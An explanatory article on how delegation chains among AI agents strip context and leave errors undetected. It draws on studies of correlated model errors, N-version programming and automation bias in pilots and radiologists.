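# Delegation chains between AI systems and the loss of independent error checking

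## How AI agents come to rely on one another

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions or uses tools to finish a task. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of examples. Agents increasingly delegate, handing parts of their work to other agents and building on the results. When the second agent delegates part of its share to a third, the agents form a delegation chain, in which work passes down and results pass back up.

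Delegation saves time and money, and it lets a system take on jobs too large for one agent. But the agent that gives the final answer has often never seen the material the answer is based on. A mistake made near the bottom of the chain may then pass through several agents and reach the user, even though any of those agents could have recognised it if given the right information.

### Agents, tools and subagents

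A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes three repeating steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. The action is usually a tool call, in which the model writes a short structured request, for instance to search the web or open a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the computing load that coding agents create, describes the same cycle, with tool calls and results alternating until the model returns a final answer.

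The model's context is the text it can use at any step (its instructions, the conversation so far, and the tool results). The context has a limited size.

An AI agent can use another agent as a tool. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. A subagent does one of the parts and reports back. The orchestrator sends a subagent a request and gets text back, much as it would with a search engine, but the subagent's text is based on what another model has already read and selected. An intermediary is any agent in a chain that receives a result from one system and passes something based on it to another.

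### One question, three agents

In a hypothetical case, a school's business manager asks an AI agent that serves as a personal assistant whether heat pumps would lower the main building's heating bill. Earlier in the conversation, the manager mentioned that the building is old and that there is no money to insulate it.

The assistant asks a research agent how much heat pumps reduce heating costs in older schools. The research agent searches the web and finds a 90-page evaluation of a public programme. It gives the file to a document reader and asks only what savings the evaluation reports. The reader replies that costs fell by 30 percent on average. According to a footnote on page 61, nearly all the schools in the programme insulated their roofs in the same year. The reader had the footnote in its context, but the question did not mention insulation, and the reply leaves it out. The research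 agent then reports that heat pumps save older schools about 30 percent, and the assistant tells the manager to expect that saving.

| Agent | What it sees | What it does not see |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Personal assistant | The manager's conversation, including the remark about insulation; the research agent's report | The search results; the evaluation; the reader's reply |
| Research agent | The assistant's request; its own search results; the reader's reply | The manager's conversation; the text of the evaluation |
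| Document reader | The research agent's question; the whole evaluation | The manager's conversation; the assistant's request; the other search results |

Each agent answered the question it received. An agent needed both the remark about insulation and the footnote to notice the error, and no agent in the chain had both.

Current products divide information in much the same way. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its coding agent Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with its own standing instructions, the text of the request, its tool definitions and, in most cases, the project's file of general notes. It does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. The parent receives only the subagent's final message, which it may summarize again in its own response. OpenCode, another coding agent, also returns only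 the final text, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems.

Designers can pass more information to subagents. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check, subagents cannot see the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator can attach background files, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with their counterexamples. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork of the assistant, sent to read the evaluation itself, would have had the remark about insulation in its context when it reached the footnote. A fork of the research agent would not, because the research agent never saw the manager's conversation. Even a fork returns only its final message, so the parent must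 still trust its reading or repeat it.

Much therefore depends on how well the delegating agent writes its request. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises that every request state the exact question, the sources and tools allowed, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The advice is sensible, but following it requires the delegating agent to know in advance which details will matter. In the example, the assistant had no particular reason to think the savings figure depended on insulation.

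### Why agents delegate

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives limited context as the first reason to delegate. It recommends a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that the main agent will not need again. Delegation can also cut costs, because an orchestrator can send simple work to a cheaper and faster model. Independent parts can run at the same time, so the whole job takes only as long as its slowest part. A subagent can also have specialist instructions and a restricted set of tools. For example, a document reader that can open files but not change them cannot damage them by accident.

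Delegation saves context because most of the material stays with the subagent, but that material includes whatever the orchestrator would need to check the answer. An orchestrator that reopened every file would lose much of the saving. Delegating to a cheaper model also means that the weaker model reads the source, while the stronger one works from the weaker model's account.

Often no person decides whether a particular handoff happens. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another source-code study, reports that in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the model itself decides when to start a subagent, what task to assign it and when to collect the result. Products do limit how deep delegation can go. Claude Code allows three layers of nesting, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, while OpenCode by default does not let a subagent start its own subagents.

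### How common delegation is

The best evidence comes from software development, where delegation is already routine in some products. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent. The sample consists of early adopters who chose to publish their logs, and about 16 percent of all sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The 48 percent figure also counts a session with one quick file search the same as a session with dozens of subagents.

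Models differ greatly in how readily they delegate. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions about large bodies of code, a kind of task they consider especially suited to delegation. Claude Opus 4.6 used a subagent in 96 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 99 percent. Two Gemini models also had a delegation tool but used it in about 1 percent of trials or fewer. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the gap suggests that any single figure for how often AI agents delegate would be misleading.

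A model that delegates can create many subagents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined runs in which coding agents had several subagents working at once. On the hard tasks of one benchmark, Claude Code created about 134 subagents per task on average, with about 25 active at the peak. These counts do not measure how much of the finished product the subagents made. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) permitted delegation without requiring it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started between 4 and 20 subagents per run, yet in 29 of 30 runs the subagents wrote none of the product's code. Anything they contributed in those runs reached the product through the main agent, which makes the main agent's treatment of their reports more important.

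How much AI agents in business rely on one another is less clear, mainly because most surveys measure something else. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from large organisations reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents. Neither figure shows that the agents pass work to one another. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, but in those cases a person delegates the work.

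Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups directly, and concluded that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely design agents to coordinate, with coding tools as the main exception. In some customer-service systems, one agent routes a query to a specialist. These handoffs typically pass on the full original context, which makes the kind of loss in the heat-pump example unlikely.

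Chains can also form without anyone designing them. Reid and colleagues point out that agents working for different people may meet through shared documents, calendars or code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) reports on 519 proposed code changes in which CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, applied automatic fixes. Of these, 81 followed work that credited another coding agent, such as Claude, Codex or Devin. These cases show one company's agent taking another's output as its starting point, though the sample does not measure overall use.

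### Compliance and monitoring along a chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows a term from the study of human organisations to describe what can go wrong as delegation chains lengthen. Workers who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without critical thought or moral scrutiny. According to the paper, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, and a model complies with any request that breaks no firm rule. If A delegates to B and B to C, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding pass down the chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

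As a remedy, they propose that agents recognise when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and then challenge the delegator or ask a person. In the school's case, the research agent might have asked whether the building was due for any other work.

The zone of indifference is the range of requests passed down a delegation chain that an agent accepts without examining them. An agent may also accept a range of results passed back up the chain without examining them. This is a natural extension of the idea, but it needs its own evidence. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework and report no experiment on how wide either range is in present models.

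The paper also describes the problem of transitive monitoring. When agent A delegates work to B and B delegates it to C, A can monitor B but may be unable to monitor C. A has no agreement with C, B may not want to reveal its supplier, and the links in the chain may use different monitoring methods or privacy rules. The paper's practical solution is attestation, in which B monitors C, writes a report on C's performance, signs it cryptographically and sends it to A. A then checks only B's ability to check C, so the scheme works only if A has grounds to trust that ability, such as a certificate from a third party.

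A signature shows who sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the report is right. The research agent could truthfully attest that the document reader had finished its task, and give the work a high quality score, without opening page 61.

### Reliance, deference, and panels

It can still be reasonable for one agent to rely on another. Deference means adopting another system's result instead of doing one's own reasoning or checking. Appropriate reliance means deferring more in cases where the other system is more reliable. For example, the research agent might reasonably accept the reader's account of plain prose but open the file itself when the answer comes from a table with footnotes.

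How often an agent accepts another agent's answers does not show whether its reliance is appropriate. Suppose a reader agent returns 100 answers, 95 of them right, and the research agent accepts 95 and rejects 5. Its reliance was perfect if it rejected the 5 wrong answers, but if it rejected 5 right ones, it accepted every error. The acceptance rate is 95% in both cases. The same problem arises in studying automation bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking.

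A chain also differs from a panel, in which several agents answer the same question and someone compares the answers. Three document readers that each read the evaluation would form a panel, and if only one mentioned the insulation, the disagreement would alert the research agent. The assistant, the research agent and the reader form a chain, in which each agent above the reader relies on the answer from the agent below and has no second answer to compare it with. An orchestrator with many subagents has many short chains rather than a panel if each subagent takes a different part of the task.

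### The argument in four premises

The case that delegation weakens error checking can be put as follows.

1. Agents usually adopt what other agents return.
2. The handoff removes something needed to catch an error.
3. Later checks share the same information or the same weaknesses.
4. Reliance weakens the ability to check.

Therefore, errors pass that one careful agent would have caught.

An error gets past an intermediary when the intermediary adopts the result and also lacks the means to see what is wrong with it, as happened with the heat pumps. Frequent adoption does little harm if the agent still catches the wrong results, and a handoff that strips away evidence does little harm if the agent goes back to the source. Several checks along a long chain may amount to little more than one, because the agents share information and weaknesses. An agent also cannot always resume checking when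 the stakes are high, because its ability to check may have weakened.

All four are claims about what tends to happen, so they may hold for one kind of chain and fail for another. The conclusion also compares the chain with "one careful agent", which is not always available. A single agent that had to hold the manager's conversation, all the search results and a 90-page evaluation in one context might well miss the footnote too, in which case the chain was no worse at catching this error.

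## When a second check is independent

A second check helps only when the first one fails. Two checkers that each catch 80 percent of errors will together catch 96 percent if their failures are independent, but only 80 percent if they miss the same errors. Their combined accuracy depends on how often they fail together, which their individual accuracy does not determine. According to the third premise of the argument, agents in a delegation chain often miss the same errors.

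### What independence means

Two events A and B are statistically independent if learning that A has happened does not change the probability of B, written P(B | A) = P(B). The probability that both happen is then P(A) × P(B). If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of errors get past both.

Error checking needs slightly less than statistical independence. An independent check is one whose chance of missing an error does not rise because another system made or missed it. A checker that did better than usual on errors that others miss would not be statistically independent, but it would be a very good checker. Two systems' errors are correlated when they occur on the same cases more often than expected by chance.

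Two checkers that never communicate can still miss the same errors more often than independent checkers would. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot and each checker misses 5 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 35 percent. Each checker then misses 20 percent overall, so if they were independent, both would miss the same error 4 percent of the time. But if their misses are unrelated within each group, both miss 0.25 percent of the easy errors and 12.25 percent of the hard ones, or 6.25 percent overall. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general theory for computer programs in 1985.

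### Three ways to lose independence

A checker may fail to examine evidence it could have obtained. In the heat-pump example, the assistant could have asked for the evaluation and searched it for other building work, but it accepted the research agent's report. An agent that skips checks at random is a weak checker but can still be an independent one. It loses that independence when it skips checks because another agent has already approved the result.

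The checker may look at the same faulty information. A second assistant given only the research agent's report would also have expected a 30 percent saving, however carefully it reasoned, because the report omitted the footnote about insulation.

The checker may also have the same weaknesses as the system that made the error. If one document reader leaves out a footnote, a second one built on the same model and given the same file and question might well leave it out too.

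Agents can make the same errors without seeing one another's answers. When they do see them, they may also copy them, as in an information cascade, where each decider follows earlier ones and ignores private evidence. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish "monoculture collapse", in which similar models fail on the same inputs, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors.

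### What a check is worth

If each step in a ten-step chain is right 95 percent of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and nothing repairs them, the chain is right 0.95^10 of the time, or about 60 percent. Adding a check at every step that catches and corrects 80 percent of new errors cuts the error rate per step from 5 percent to 1 percent, so the chain is right 0.99^10 of the time, or about 90 percent. If the agents perform that check on only a quarter of the steps, chosen at random, the chain is right about 66 percent of the time. Real agent systems will not follow the formula exactly, because an error at one step can change the odds of an error at the next.

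Several checks on a single result behave differently. Suppose 10 percent of results are wrong, and each checker misses 20 percent of errors when it looks.

| Arrangement | Chance that an error gets past every checker | Undetected errors per 10,000 results |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No checker | 100% | 1,000 |
| One checker | 20% | 200 |
| Three independent checkers | 0.8% | 8 |
| Three checkers with a shared blind spot | 10.1% | 101 |
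| Three checkers that each look a quarter of the time | 51.2% | 512 |

With the shared blind spot, all three checkers miss the same tenth of errors, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each checker still misses 20 percent of errors overall, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the blind spot. But once the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it 56 percent of the time, and once both have missed it, the third misses it 91 percent of the time. Even with a hundred such checkers, about 1 percent of all results would be undetected errors, because none of the checkers can catch the shared tenth.

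In the last row, each checker misses 80 percent of errors overall (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) and decides separately whether to look. If all three skipped the same cases, perhaps because those cases looked routine, 752 errors would get through instead of 512. With these invented figures, not looking lets through far more errors than a shared blind spot does.

Misleading evidence can have a similar effect on a vote. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) considers nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question, each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96 percent of cases. Krishnamaneni then supposes that in one case out of ten a shared failure, such as a faulty source, raises every agent's error rate to 80 percent, which makes the majority wrong in 11.57 percent of all cases. A single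 agent's error rate rises only from 20 to 26 percent, so the vote is still better than one agent, but by much less.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers encountered this problem in the 1970s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. They hoped this would be very reliable because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

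Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

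Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 inputs with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

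About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so local teaching does not explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested.

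Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several former students rejected Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs did not fail independently. They objected that the programs were small, that the screening was too light, and that the students had followed no prescribed method. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the rival study at Avizienis's university had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same input, which different faults can also cause. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. That experiment also found that failures were not independent, and its team included one of the critics.

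That answers the objection that the result was a fluke, but it does not show how much a stricter process would help, because nobody had run a controlled comparison. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

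Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each wrote one program from the original specification. Of these programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This was the most common mistake, and it appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. The experiment again used a single specification, so the ratio of 429 to 115 is weak evidence about other tasks, but changing the company, the model and the language together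 did not make the failures independent here.

### Measuring shared errors between language models

Two accurate language models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so researchers comparing models must adjust for accuracy, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains. If two independent models are each right 90 percent of the time, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both are wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent. Two independent models with 50 percent accuracy match on only half.

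A measure called error consistency removes the matches that accuracy alone would produce:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models, each 90 percent accurate, are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, they would match this way on 82 percent. This gives k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where k is 0 when the match rate is what independent errors would produce and 1 when the models always match. Both models are wrong on 5.5 percent of questions, rather than the 1 percent expected under independence. For two models with 50 percent accuracy, the same 91 percent match rate gives a k of 0.82.

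Error consistency counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. Goel and colleagues developed CAPA, which treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability a model assigns to every option, not only its top choice. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models had more overlap in their mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

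*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they averaged 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

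Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general, and counts only the agreement beyond that. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, a modest excess remained. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it ranged from about 0.17 for pairs whose written output was most alike in structure to about 0.09 for the least alike.

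The stricter baseline is suited to testing whether two particular models are unusually similar. It leaves out too much for someone who relies on one agent to catch another's errors, because a tempting wrong answer that misleads both agents still goes undetected. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their programs, holding that shared failures matter to the user whatever the reason for them.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious worry, because they can make two models that answer correctly appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question on which four models from two companies all chose D while the key listed B. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of questions asking for rough numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the key's entries as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the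 models' average error per question by only about 5 percent. Different models' errors correlated at roughly 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values, so bad keys are unlikely to be the main cause of the correlation.

### Do better models fail more alike?

Both 2025 studies found more overlap among stronger models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, since superseded, that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of one test set. Their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did on the same items, hardly changed the correlation among the leading models.

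Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models provide as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, provide about as much as 3.5. The effective number doesn't account for the judges' accuracy. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5 percent of items, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

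The evidence from code points the other way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined programs written for 224 contest problems by twelve models, mostly small or older ones. Failures overlapped well beyond chance, especially on edge cases such as maximum input sizes. Weak models tended to fail alike, but the stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. These results may differ from the multiple-choice results because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. No study has tested that explanation on the same models, so it is too early to conclude that errors generally become more correlated as models improve.

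Nogueira and colleagues also found that majority voting among three or five versions achieved about 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, the share fell to about a quarter. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, which suggests that giving a second copy of a model a new prompt is a poor substitute for using a different model.

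Human checkers also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the 0.77 is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The size of the gap between the models and people is uncertain, because the human range comes from earlier research.

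### Whether a correlated check is better than none

An extra check is usually worth adding even when it isn't fully independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on about one input in 1,400, while in groups of three, a majority failed on about one in 25,000. This improvement of about eighteenfold is large, though their failure counts imply that independent programs would have brought the rate down to roughly one in 900,000, an improvement of more than six hundredfold.

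Ron and colleagues tested majority voting in every possible group of three from their 48 programs. Voting removed nearly all the individual mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one. It cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. The others failed on an average of 416 of the 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed together.

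A check can do harm, though, if it is allowed to overrule a better answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option in 87 percent of cases. Krishnamaneni's calculation includes a verifier that is wrong 2 percent of the time on ordinary cases but always wrong when the shared failure occurs. If the verifier decides every case, the error rate is 11.80 percent, slightly higher than the 11.57 percent for the vote it replaces.

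False alarms matter for the same reason. In the example where 10 percent of results are wrong, suppose one checker has already cut this to 2 percent. An independent second checker would catch errors in another 1.6 percent of all results, but one with the shared blind spot would catch only about 0.9 percent. If the second checker also spoiled 1 percent of the correct results by wrongly "fixing" them, it would still reduce total errors if it were independent, but would slightly increase them if it shared the blind spot.

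People may also give up other safeguards because a check exists. Avizienis had suggested that running several versions might allow developers to test each one less, which is safe only if the versions rarely fail together. An organisation might likewise drop human review because three agents approve every result. It would expect 8 undetected errors in 10,000 results if it assumed the agents were independent, but the shared blind spot would let through about 101.

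## How pilots and doctors follow automated advice

What another system has already reported can affect whether a checker looks at the evidence. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1990s, first with pilots and then with doctors, because both groups work with automated systems that are usually right. In most of the experiments, people had enough information to see that the system was wrong, so missing information does not explain why some followed it anyway.

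Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because an automated system did not flag it. In the heat-pump example, the research agent would make a commission error by passing on a figure that the reader had misread. It would make an omission error by assuming the evaluation had no important footnotes because the reader mentioned none.

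### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) ran a simulator test with pilots used to glass cockpits, where computer screens have replaced most of the separate dials. The researchers programmed the crew-alerting display to give a false engine fire warning. No other instrument showed a fire. Every pilot shut the engine down, according to a NASA review of cockpit automation, *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017).

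Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They also tended to remember seeing other signs of fire, although the simulator had shown none. These false memories suggest that the pilots did not knowingly trust the message over conflicting evidence, though people's memories can also shift to fit a decision they have already made.

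Pilots cannot act on a false alert in a cockpit without an alerting system, so commission errors have no exact counterpart there. The nearest comparison comes from a separate study, described in Aviation Today, in which 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

### The same task with and without an aid

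Omission errors allow a more direct test, because two groups can face the same event, one with an aid that fails to flag it and one with no aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short sessions of a simple flight task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

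The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 41 percent of those six (2.44 events), while students without it missed 3 percent (0.18 events). For another six events, the aid recommended the wrong response, and students followed that advice an average of 65 percent of the time (3.92 events). Only one student rejected all six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

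Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who did not. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If people's behaviour stayed the same and all mistakes were equally serious, such an aid would be worth having as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five.

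A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students with the aid scored barely higher, even though they also had gauges they knew to be accurate. They caught some of the aid's mistakes but made about as many of their own. Students without the aid got nearly all of the 12 critical events right, so noticing the aid's mistakes did not take unusual skill. If the aided students had done as well on those 12 events, they would have scored about 95.

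### A second crew member

A second person watching the same instruments is the closest human counterpart to a second agent checking the same result. Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but was also given 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

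On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong recommendations. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in a 2000 journal article.

If one person misses 31 percent of unannounced events, as the crews did on average, two people with unrelated lapses of attention would both miss only about 10 percent. An improvement that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. A second person might still help under other conditions. In this study, the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to speak up and persuade the pilot in time.

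Experienced crews made the same errors. NASA ran a parallel experiment with two-person crews of pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. The experiment had no single pilots for comparison, so it could not show how much the second pilot helped. Mosier and colleagues report that in a 2001 study of the false fire warning, two crews left the engine running. The check worked for both because someone had looked at the other instruments and noticed that none showed a fire.

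### Doctors and wrong suggestions

A 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covered 74 studies of automation bias, with a focus on health care. In the studies they could pool, wrong advice from a decision support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. This is much less than the difference in Skitka's student experiment, but doctors make many mistakes on difficult cases without any advice, which leaves less room for a large relative increase.

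Later experiments with medical images found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best known, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

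Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The drops would probably differ in size in a clinic, because the researchers chose the suggestions themselves, the 30 percent error rate was far above that of systems in use, and no patient depended on the readings.

In an experiment on omission errors, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Because they read the same cases both times, the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the drop. With the AI, the readers were no longer independent checks on its misses. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

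Language models give advice in a different form, usually a diagnosis with an argument for it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions, even though every participant had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

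Wrong advice from people can also mislead doctors. When researchers presented the same wrong advice as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount. Some of what psychologists call automation bias may therefore be a general weakness in how people take advice. This makes it more plausible that one AI agent could mislead another in a similar way, but only experiments on the models can establish that.

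### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people turn their attention elsewhere. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency, or failing to monitor an automated system adequately, to excessive trust and inattention, which long experience of a reliable system can make worse. In earlier experiments, Parasuraman and other colleagues found that people were more complacent when they had several tasks at once and the automation was consistently reliable than when they had only one task or the reliability varied. Pilots and air traffic controllers, like students, detected fewer problems when they had automated support.

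Attention cannot be the whole explanation. If the aid in Skitka's experiment had freed the students to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved. It did not, and they did not report putting in less effort than students without an aid. In another experiment, placing the monitoring display more centrally did not remove complacency, so the problem was not simply that people were looking at a different part of the screen.

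Checking also takes effort, which following the advice avoids. Skitka tested how people choose when checking takes no effort. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of risk and stated reliability. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their choices averaged 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar experiments with a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

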